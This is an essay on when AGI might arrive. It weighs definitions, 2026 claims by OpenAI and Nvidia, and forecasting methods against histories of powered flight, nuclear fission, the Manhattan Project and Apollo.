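# Whether building AGI resembles past inventions, and what the history of breakthroughs says about when it arrives

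## What is being compared, and how a comparison becomes a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical human. It was a topic for speculation for decades, but several of the largest AI companies now aim to build it. People who try to say when it will arrive, or whether it already has, often argue from the history of technology, citing the aeroplane, the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and fusion power. These comparisons lead to very different dates. The United States put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Physicists have pursued fusion power since the 1950s, and no commercial plant runs yet.

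A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Every timeline depends on what counts as AGI, which is hard to define.

### What would count

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In the report's thought experiment, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the population of a whole research field, spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at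 the board game Go. A system that matched experts at everything without surpassing them would fall somewhere between the two definitions, and the report does not name this category.

These definitions are deliberately loose. They are based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Simpler tasks count for more, because a task's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. An idealised agent called AIXI attains the maximum possible score, but no real computer could run it. The scale is continuous and has no point marking where human-level intelligence begins, so somebody has to choose the threshold for AGI.

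AGI is harder to identify in real systems because their abilities are uneven, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends heavily on how many tasks count as "most". Current models already exceed people at many things, so the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will be superhuman at many of them. In practice, the date of AGI becomes the date when enough of the remaining weaknesses have been fixed, and how many are enough is a matter of judgement. The human baseline also changes with the tools people have. A person with a good textbook can do more than a person without one, and if any tool were allowed, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by comparing AGI with today's individuals and superintelligence with experts using 2010 technology.

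The definition of AGI alone can shift a forecast by about three years. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had one question on when the first "weakly general" AI system would appear and another on the first "general" one. The median forecast was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip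 maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

Neither man gave a test for AGI. Huang's post, which the Times of Oman printed in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), contains only the number of Nvidia chips that OpenAI trained Astra on, the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, the announcement of AGI, congratulations, and the number of chips coming online next. In March he had offered a criterion, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that he did not mention it in the September post. She also reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, who sells the chips, had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

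Brockman was more candid about the vagueness, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The term once had legal weight because AGI would trigger a provision in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. That trigger has been removed, so there is one less reason to settle the matter formally.

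The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many tests that researchers have proposed, including Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the "coffee test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A machine could pass one and fail the other. The society concludes that no generally accepted empirical test exists, and that nobody has yet measured Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions.

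Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage list ten tasks and treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of "a well-educated adult" concrete, but it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do. A system could be well above the median person and still fail.

The economist Basil Halperin told her that by the well-educated-adult standard, AGI has "absolutely" not arrived. He cited the three hours he spent supervising GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it is about the earlier model.

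Halperin prefers to look for AGI in its economic effects. As a rule of thumb, he expects each extra percentage point of growth to add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of growth around 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, and they are not. Real rates are a good test of whether markets expect an economic explosion, but a poorer test of whether AGI exists, since a machine could match the median human and still change the economy slowly. Genewein and colleagues allow for that outcome, in which AGI matters about as much as the internet did.

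### Missing principles and sudden jumps

Brockman also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He was taking a side on a historical question, whether breakthroughs come gradually or suddenly. People tend to confuse this with the question of whether the builders of AGI already have the principles they need, so that only engineering, money and time remain, or still need an idea about intelligence that nobody has had yet.

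It is tempting to pair these off, so that engineering is steady and discovery is sudden. History has examples of every combination.

Computer chips are engineering on known principles, and they improved gradually. Physicists understood the transistor before there was a chip industry, and for six decades manufacturers have increased the computing power a dollar buys by about 50% a year. The Suez Canal also relied on known principles, since people had dug canals for millennia, but its payoff was sudden. Ships gained nothing during ten years of digging, until the canal opened in November 1869 and shortened the sea route from London to Bombay by about two-fifths.

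Technology can advance gradually or suddenly before anyone understands the principle behind it. Engine builders reduced the coal consumption of steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot, in 1824, began to work out what limits the efficiency of any heat engine. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in late 1895, when no theory had led anyone to expect them, and within weeks doctors were using them to photograph broken bones.

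So an answer to one question does not settle the other. Smooth progress in AI would not show that no idea is missing, because steam engines improved smoothly too. Nor would a missing idea show that AGI is far away, since it could take a century to find or turn up next week. Röntgen was not looking for X-rays when he found them. Whether progress looks smooth or sudden also depends on what is measured. The canal grew longer month by month, but the voyage became shorter in a single day, when the canal opened.

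The answer may also be mixed. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, paradigm shifts (wholly new architectures or training methods), large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Scaling is clearly engineering, while a paradigm shift needs a new idea, and all four routes could run at once. They also suspect that the arrival of AGI may bring a series of large changes across science and technology rather than one great step.

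### An argument about technology in general

Neither question is specific to AI. Similarly, Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as disagreements about how technology changes, and that the technical facts of AI play a smaller part than the participants suppose. They distinguish "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly alter society, from "skeptics", a more varied group who do not believe that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

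Both camps have strong and weak variants. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is a strong transformationalist who regards the transformation as inevitable, even as humanity's destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weaker view that it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves technically feasible. Fisher and Severini trace the split between the camps to beliefs about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long term.

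This argument is a useful corrective to simply deferring to "the experts", because knowing how to train a language model does not make a person an authority on the long-run shape of technological progress. But it goes too far as a complete account of the debate. The amount of computing power behind a model is a matter of record, and so is whether the model can do a day's programming unaided. Such facts have changed a good deal since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and those changes should affect people's opinions. The argument does hold in a narrower form, since two people can agree on every measurement to date and still disagree about what comes next. One may see the early stretch of a long exponential where the other sees the steep part of an S-curve that is about to flatten, and the two curves can look the same until the flattening begins.

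### From a comparison to a date

The simplest way to get a date from history is to pick one past project and apply its schedule to AGI. If AGI is like Apollo, it should arrive eight years after the decision to spend serious money, though the date of that decision is open to dispute. If it is like fusion, it will take much longer. But the choice of project largely determines the answer before any evidence is considered. Single cases are more useful for refuting generalisations. For example, one breakthrough that experts failed to foresee is enough to show that experts don't always notice when a breakthrough is coming.

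A forecaster can instead estimate a probability by counting successes across many similar past cases, known as a reference class. If projects in the class have succeeded at a steady rate, with probability *p* in each year, the chance of success within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance reaches 50% after 69 years if *p* is 1%, after about 14 years if it is 5%, and after about 7 years if it is 10%. The main weakness of this method is that AGI belongs to many classes at once, and their success rates differ. The rate may be low for "grand scientific ambitions" and is probably much higher for "well-funded engineering programmes with a string of recent successes". Forecasts based on these two classes could easily differ by half a century, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

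The remaining method is to extend a trend. Genewein and colleagues do this for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms need about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same result. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by 11.25 each year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten.

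Turning this into a date for AGI also requires an estimate of how much effective compute AGI needs. If it needs a thousand times today's level, the trend gets there in three years, and if it needs a million times, in six. If investment stays flat, so that only hardware and algorithms improve, the waits stretch to about four and a half years and nine. The main weakness of trend extension is that it projects how much effective compute will be available, not how much AGI needs, and growth may slow before reaching that amount. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the same exponential growth in effective compute might produce exponential growth in what the best models can do, merely linear growth, or anything in between.

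People were extending trends in this way before computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, which he later applied to human thought. He predicted, wrongly, that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, concedes that any single technology flattens out. But he argues that another then takes over and climbs more steeply, so the overall curve stays exponential. This holds only if a successor always arrives in time, which is hard to judge without knowing whether it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

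## Case histories: powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Even people who are about to supply the missing idea can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, used this point in 2017 to argue that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI.

Yudkowsky takes the image of a fire alarm from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. People are reluctant to look panicked when others seem calm. A fire alarm gets them moving because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Yudkowsky thinks nothing will do this for AGI. He expects each advance to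 be open to argument, like the smoke, and people to go on calling AGI distant until shortly before it arrives.

Yudkowsky argues from history that major technologies often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists and sometimes to the people who build them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran one. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later put useful power from fission fifty years away, but he admits he did not keep the citation, so that story is best left out of the evidence.

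Yudkowsky also explains why people can think an invention is far off when it is close. They say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and that feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. The date depends on what the best-informed team knows, but everyone else judges from what they know themselves. Researchers also judge the difficulty by today's tools, though they will finish the job with better ones. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot putting away the dishes without breaking any.

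How much Yudkowsky establishes depends on what happened with powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction. He does not claim that a forecast of fifty years is a sign that success is two years away.

### How the Wrights solved flight

Different inventors had already developed much of what an aeroplane needed by May 1899, when Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask for reading on flight. A century earlier, the English inventor George Cayley had proposed fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, instead of flapping wings. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had measured the lift of curved wings and flown sixteen gliders, covering more than 750 feet in his best flights. Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian, had twice flown a large steam-powered model in May 1896.

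The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* divides the remaining work into wings, power and control. Wilbur thought others had laid the groundwork for the wings, and he expected car makers to develop a light enough engine. Control was the open problem. A pilot has to manage pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (one wing tip higher than the other). Designers already had elevators for pitch and rudders for yaw, but they had almost nothing for roll because most wanted a machine that would level itself.

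Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body, which worked only for small tilts. American Heritage compares a glider tilted any further to a bicycle leaning too far for a shift of weight to bring it upright. Lilienthal died in August 1896 after his glider stalled and he fell fifty feet. Powered machines were no easier to control. In France in 1890, Clément Ader hopped 185 feet at a height of eight inches, and in England in 1894, Hiram Maxim's four-ton biplane lifted off its rails and crashed. Both machines had enough power to leave the ground, but neither inventor had given much thought to steering.

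Wilbur Wright learned from watching buzzards that they twist their wing tips to keep their balance. In July 1899 he worked out how to twist a biplane's wings in a similar way, so that one side produced more lift than the other. He and his brother Orville tried the method on gliders on the North Carolina coast in 1900 and 1901.

The 1901 glider had a different fault. Engineers calculated the lift of a wing as

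L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took C from a table that Lilienthal had published. The remaining term, k, is a constant for air pressure called Smeaton's coefficient, after an eighteenth-century engineer. The glider had more than 300 square feet of wing, and it lifted much less than the formula predicted. According to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, the brothers suspected Lilienthal's measurements but knew that Smeaton's coefficient could be wrong too.

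The best source for Wilbur's famous 1901 remark is Wilbur himself, who told the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908 that he had said men would not fly for fifty years. Aviation Quotations prints the passage, in which he adds that he had refrained from all prediction ever since. In another account he wrote that flight would come, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so the two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three are recollections, and Orville's is clearly exaggerated, but Wilbur had no reason to invent a story that made him look wrong.

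According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers got home on 22 August, and a week later the engineer Octave Chanute, who had watched some of the glides, invited Wilbur to lecture in Chicago. The Commission credits this invitation with saving the project, since the Wrights were almost ready to give up.

That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and measured the lift of about 200 miniature wings. Lilienthal's table was mostly accurate. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, which engineers had taken to be 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The true value is about 0.0033, so the accepted figure overstated lift by about half. The brothers' wings were also too short and broad for Lilienthal's table to apply. So part of Wilbur's pessimism came from a wrong number in the textbooks, which he corrected within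 months.

The Wrights' 1902 glider had long, narrow wings and a movable rudder. It needed the rudder because twisting the wings increased the drag on one side and swung the nose the wrong way. The brothers made hundreds of glides with it that autumn, the longest over 600 feet. Fourteen months after their discouragement in August 1901, they had solved both lift and control.

No manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, so the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. The propeller was harder, because ship designers had no theory the brothers could borrow. The brothers treated it as a wing travelling in a spiral, which let them calculate its thrust from their wind-tunnel tables. Their propellers turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust.

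On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights. The first lasted twelve seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, only a little further than Lilienthal's best glides. By 1905 they could stay up for 38 minutes and fly more than 24 miles, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*. That is about 150 times the best distance of the first day, so most of the increase in distance came in the two years after the invention.

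At the end of 1898, five years before the first flight, nobody knew how to control roll or design an efficient aerial propeller, and few people suspected that the standard figure for air pressure was wrong. But anyone could read about Lilienthal's glides and Langley's model, or buy Chanute's 1894 survey of the field. By September 1901 an outsider could have learned more. Introducing Wilbur's Chicago lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Chanute told the audience that petrol engines now weighed as little as 12½ to 15 pounds per horsepower, and that the important problem left was stability. The engine the Wrights flew with in 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, so the audience heard two years ahead that engines were nearly light enough. Chanute could not tell them how long it would take to solve stability, and he expressed only "some hope" that people would eventually fly, for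 limited purposes.

### Langley and the newspapers

Most people who followed aviation in 1903 were watching Langley. The US government had given him $25,000 to build a full-sized machine for military use, with the prospect of $25,000 more. The Wrights' total costs would have been less than $2,000 even if they had paid themselves for their labour, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account by their biographer Fred Kelly.

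Langley believed he only had to enlarge his successful model of 1896. His money bought an excellent engine, with about 52 horsepower, more than four times that of the Wrights' engine, but he had not solved the problem of control. The model had never carried anyone, so he had learned nothing about piloting from it, and his pilot, Charles Manly, had no practice in the air. The machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903, and again on 8 December.

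The New York Times reported the first crash on its front page under the headline "Flying Machine Fiasco". The next day it ran *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial that people now quote as a classic failed prediction. The editorial said a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away, and the Wrights flew 69 days later. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* takes its title from the difference between one million years and 69 days.

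The editorial is real, but it is poor evidence of what experts thought. A newspaper writer was mocking a failed experiment, and the text transcribed by the forum user AernaLingus shows that the figure is part of a joke about how long birds took to evolve wings. A second Times editorial, on 10 December, is more sober. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes its advice that Langley stop wasting his time and money on airships. This was reasonable advice for Langley, whose machine was not close to working. Not all informed opinion was scornful. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine article of the time, praised him for an earnest attempt and regretted the newspaper comment more than the crash.

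### From "moonshine" to the first reactor

Physicists learned in the first years of the twentieth century that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy, and the press promised practical uses for it from then on. In 1903, newspapers reported that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the argument over "harnessing the atom" through the next four decades, with Nobel laureates on both sides.

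The most famous pessimist is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed talk of atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. He had good reason. His Cambridge laboratory had just split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

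Rutherford was also more careful than the legend suggests. In the version of his remark that Badash and colleagues quote, he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal". A biography of him gives a stronger version, in which he thought atomic energy was unlikely ever to be controlled commercially. By January 1936 he was saying that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy.

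A chain reaction is a way to do that, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, had already thought of it. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalls reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper and later realizing, as he crossed a London street, that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain the reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, and after twenty steps about a million. BBC's *A Point of View* notes that Szilard told the story twice with slightly different details, so he may have misremembered some of them, such as the traffic light where he says the idea came to him, but the evidence of the patent doesn't depend on his memory. He filed the first application in March 1934 and later assigned the chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

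Szilard's patent application mentioned uranium as an unstable element of the kind he needed. But he put his hopes in beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Like the Wrights, he lost time because of an error in published data. He also wanted to test all 92 elements one by one, but could not interest anyone in the job. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he might get funding in Russia, but never in England.

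Meanwhile several laboratories were splitting uranium without realising it. Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and thought it had made new, heavier elements. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent years trying to identify them. No one was looking for large fragments, because every known reaction had only chipped small pieces off a nucleus. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist as eminent as Rutherford, said of practical nuclear energy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

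In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that one of the supposed heavy products was barium, an element about half the weight of uranium. Over Christmas Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had stretched like a drop of liquid and broken in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Chemical reactions release a few electron volts per atom.

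On 21 December, before he had heard of this, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. He had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, but his last promising element, indium, had failed, so he was giving up in the same month that chemists found the element that would make it work. He cabled on 26 January 1939 to cancel the letter. This is a better example for Yudkowsky than either of the ones he uses, because it rests on dated correspondence.

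The evidence about Fermi is weaker. Around the start of February 1939, Szilard urged him to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when pressed he put the chance at 10%. This figure comes from tapes that Szilard recorded some twenty years later, and Yudkowsky's "90% confidence" is the same figure subtracted from 100%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the story.

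Even if the number is exact, Fermi's estimate was defensible. A chain reaction needs spare neutrons, and nobody yet knew whether splitting uranium released any. A physicist whom Szilard visited in Washington that January makes the same point in an interview on Web of Stories. Frisch thought the existence of uranium ore was evidence against a chain reaction, since the ore had not exploded. Experiments detected the neutrons in March, and Fermi immediately gave up the doubt he had held for about six weeks. That same month he told the US Navy that a controlled reaction or an explosion might be possible, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American history.

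The remaining work took more than three years, and as late as the summer of 1940 nobody knew whether a chain reaction was possible. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so the reaction sustains itself if at least 40% of them split another nucleus. In a small pile, too many escape through the surface, and impurities absorb others. More than 99% of the uranium is uranium-238, which also tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, while slow neutrons readily split the rare uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi therefore turned to graphite, which slows neutrons and, if pure enough, absorbs very few of them.

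Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite, first at Columbia University and then in Chicago, where one sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Every earlier pile had fallen short, however much it improved on the one before. This is a threshold effect, in which steady progress on one quantity produces a sudden result once that quantity passes a minimum.

Five years before that day, in December 1937, the missing piece was a phenomenon nobody had predicted. Outsiders could read about neutrons and calculate from published atomic masses that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, but Badash and colleagues found almost no sign that anyone had speculated about doing it. In 1939, by contrast, a newspaper reader could follow nearly everything. The New York Times covered fission within days, and by spring physicists were arguing in public about whether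 their experiments might blow up miles of landscape. American physicists began to censor themselves effectively in mid-1940, and the reactor started up in secret. With no further news, an outsider might well have concluded that little was happening in the field.

### Choosing cases in hindsight

Yudkowsky's examples are essentially accurate, and Bohr and Szilard provide stronger ones. A leading expert's belief that success is decades away is therefore weak evidence that it is. These cases can't be used to measure how weak the evidence is, because people remember them for being surprising.

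Suppose that a forecaster, before hearing from any expert, gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that experts say "decades" in 90% of the cases where a technology is further off than that. If experts also say "decades" in 60% of the cases where it is close, their saying so should lower the forecaster's estimate only to about 14%. If they say it in just 5% of the close cases, the estimate should fall to about 1%. The Wrights and Fermi prove that experts sometimes say "decades" when a technology is close. Estimating how often they do would require a list of technologies that were not chosen for being surprising.

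The chain reaction also suggests that pessimism is more informative at some stages than at others. Doubters before December 1938 did not know that fission existed, so their doubts were weak evidence about when a chain reaction would be achieved. After that, experts argued about measurable quantities and revised their views within weeks. Some of the remaining pessimism was quite accurate. Bohr said in April 1939 that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", and the American project did become enormous. How much weight to give sceptics about AGI therefore depends partly on whether they doubt a known plan or point to a gap that nobody knows how to fill.

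Yudkowsky's forecast about AI researchers now looks dated. He expected that, before the end, people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. In September 2026, OpenAI and Nvidia made announcements that went further than calling it imminent. When builders are this confident, the history of mistaken optimism matters at least as much as the history of mistaken pessimism.

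Forecasts have also often been too optimistic, sometimes about the same inventions. Cayley, who understood flight better than anyone else alive, wrote in 1809 that he was "perfectly confident" it would soon carry families and their goods. The first powered aeroplane flight came 94 years later and carried one man for twelve seconds. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used a computer with a vocabulary of 250 words to translate a few dozen Russian sentences into English, and claimed that machine translation would be a solved problem within three to five years. Enthusiasm collapsed in 1966, and Google's translation service became really good only after it moved to neural networks in 2016. Prototype flying cars have existed since at least 1926, but hardly anyone travels in one. The obstacles have been fuel, noise and regulation rather than a missing scientific idea.

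These cases are consistent with Yudkowsky's main point, that nobody can time such events well more than a year or two ahead. But they also show that experts being wrong about flight does not mean AGI must be close. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky probably had the right attitude in 1922. He was sure that people would one day control atomic energy, but wrote that it might happen in the near future or after a century.

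Other technologies, such as weather forecasting, had no decisive moment to predict. Newspapers began printing daily forecasts in 1861, and readers laughed at them. In 1950 a computer produced a 24-hour forecast that took about 24 hours to calculate. Telegraphs, satellites and faster computers kept improving the forecasts, and it is hard to say in which year they became good. If AGI develops like this, people could disagree about when it arrived, even long afterward.

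A determined debater can find a historical case for any conclusion, for example by answering the Wright brothers with the flying car. Even powered flight and the chain reaction support opposite conclusions about scaling. Langley had generous funding and enlarged a model that worked, but the full-size aircraft fell into a river, which seems to show that scaling up can't replace understanding. Fermi enlarged piles that could not sustain a chain reaction, using hundreds of tons of graphite, and succeeded because the pile was finally big and pure enough. People tend to remember whichever case supports what they already believe about whether AI needs only more computing power.

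Some critics conclude that forecasters should give up on comparisons and study what physics allows. For atomic energy, studying the physics showed how much energy was available, but not when anyone would release it. In 1922 the British chemist Francis Aston used his own measurements of atomic masses to calculate the energy that turning hydrogen into helium would produce. He said the hydrogen in a pint of water would drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He was right about the scale of the energy sixteen years before anyone discovered fission.

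## Case histories: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and fusion power

A century after Aston's calculation, nobody sells electricity from fusion. By contrast, the United States went from the first chain reaction to a working bomb in under three years, and from its first crewed spaceflight to the Moon in just over eight. All three projects had managers, budgets and target dates, so they resemble the way companies now pursue AGI more closely than the Wright brothers' work does. The projects differed in how much theory their builders started with, how the builders would recognise success, what share of national income was spent, how long the work took and what nearly stopped it.

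### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942. By then physicists understood the fission of uranium-235. They had also made tiny amounts of plutonium and found that it splits too. A British committee had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb ended up holding about 140 pounds of enriched uranium, but the estimate was close enough to show that an aircraft could carry a bomb. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction when Roosevelt gave his tentative approval. Fermi's pile produced one in December 1942, and Roosevelt gave final approval that month.

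Success needed no definition, because the bomb would either explode or not. The hard part was getting the material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and chemistry can't separate it from uranium-238 because the two react identically. One solution was to turn the uranium into a gas and pump it through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043, so each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Bomb material that is 90% uranium-235 has a ratio about 1,240 times that of natural uranium. Getting there takes at least

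ln(1,240) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,660 passes

even if every barrier is perfect. Engineers could do this sum before they had a barrier that worked. They started building the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943 and changed to a different type of barrier in early 1944, with construction well under way.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also paid for machines that separated the isotopes with magnets, and later for a third plant that used heat. Each method was disappointing alone, so in 1945 the operators fed the output of one plant into the next.

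Plutonium seemed to avoid the problem, since it is a different element from uranium and chemists can separate the two. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, would make it, and the designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, planned to fire one piece of it into another down a gun barrel. In April 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè tested the first reactor-made sample and found that it gave off far more neutrons than earlier samples from a cyclotron. Some of the plutonium had absorbed an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously. No gun could bring the two pieces fully together before the stray neutrons started the reaction, so the bomb would blow itself apart with a small fraction of its intended force.

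Los Alamos abandoned the gun design for its plutonium bomb in July 1944 and reorganised around implosion, which a small group there had studied since 1943. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The mass needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts the required mass to a quarter. But the compression has to be almost perfectly even. The designers combined fast and slow explosives to shape the shock wave, and developed detonators that all fired within about a millionth of a second of each other. They tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, a year after abandoning the gun design.

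The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the project's original cost estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much, yet the first bomb test came only about seven months after the planned period ended. The managers came close to their date because they could spend almost anything. In February 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever it asked for, without knowing what the money was for.

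Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* puts Hanford and Oak Ridge at around 80% of the total and Los Alamos at 4%. German officials considered the same physics in 1942 and decided against a crash programme because they concluded that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Their estimate was about right, at least for a country that could afford the factories.

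### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing by the end of the decade, the United States had put one man in space, for fifteen minutes. But the theory was old. Newton's laws gave the orbits, and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the equation for rockets in 1903:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses before and after it burns its fuel. Going from Earth orbit to the Moon takes a change in speed of about 3.1 kilometres per second. The engine Apollo used for this had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second, so the spacecraft had to weigh about 2.1 times as much before the burn as after it. Engineers could therefore calculate how big a rocket they needed years before they had one.

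Apollo's planners used such calculations to choose the route to the Moon. Landing a whole spacecraft there and flying it home would have taken a rocket much bigger than the Saturn V. In July 1962 NASA decided instead to leave the return ship in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, so that the fuel for the trip home never had to land or take off again. The two craft then had to meet in lunar orbit. No one had done this even in Earth orbit, so NASA practised it there in 1965 and 1966.

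Apollo's rocket engineers worried most about pressure waves in the F-1, the Saturn V's main engine. It burned fuel so fast that these waves could build up in the chamber and destroy it within a fraction of a second. Engineers could not reliably predict the waves or solve the problem from theory, so they set off small bombs inside running engines to start them, then changed the metal plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died out by themselves. This took roughly 2,000 full-scale tests. A worse setback came in January 1967, when a fire in a capsule during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no crew for more than twenty months.

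Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Some of NASA's early plans had aimed for 1967, but officials had asked for a deadline at the end of the decade to leave some slack, and the program used nearly all of it. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

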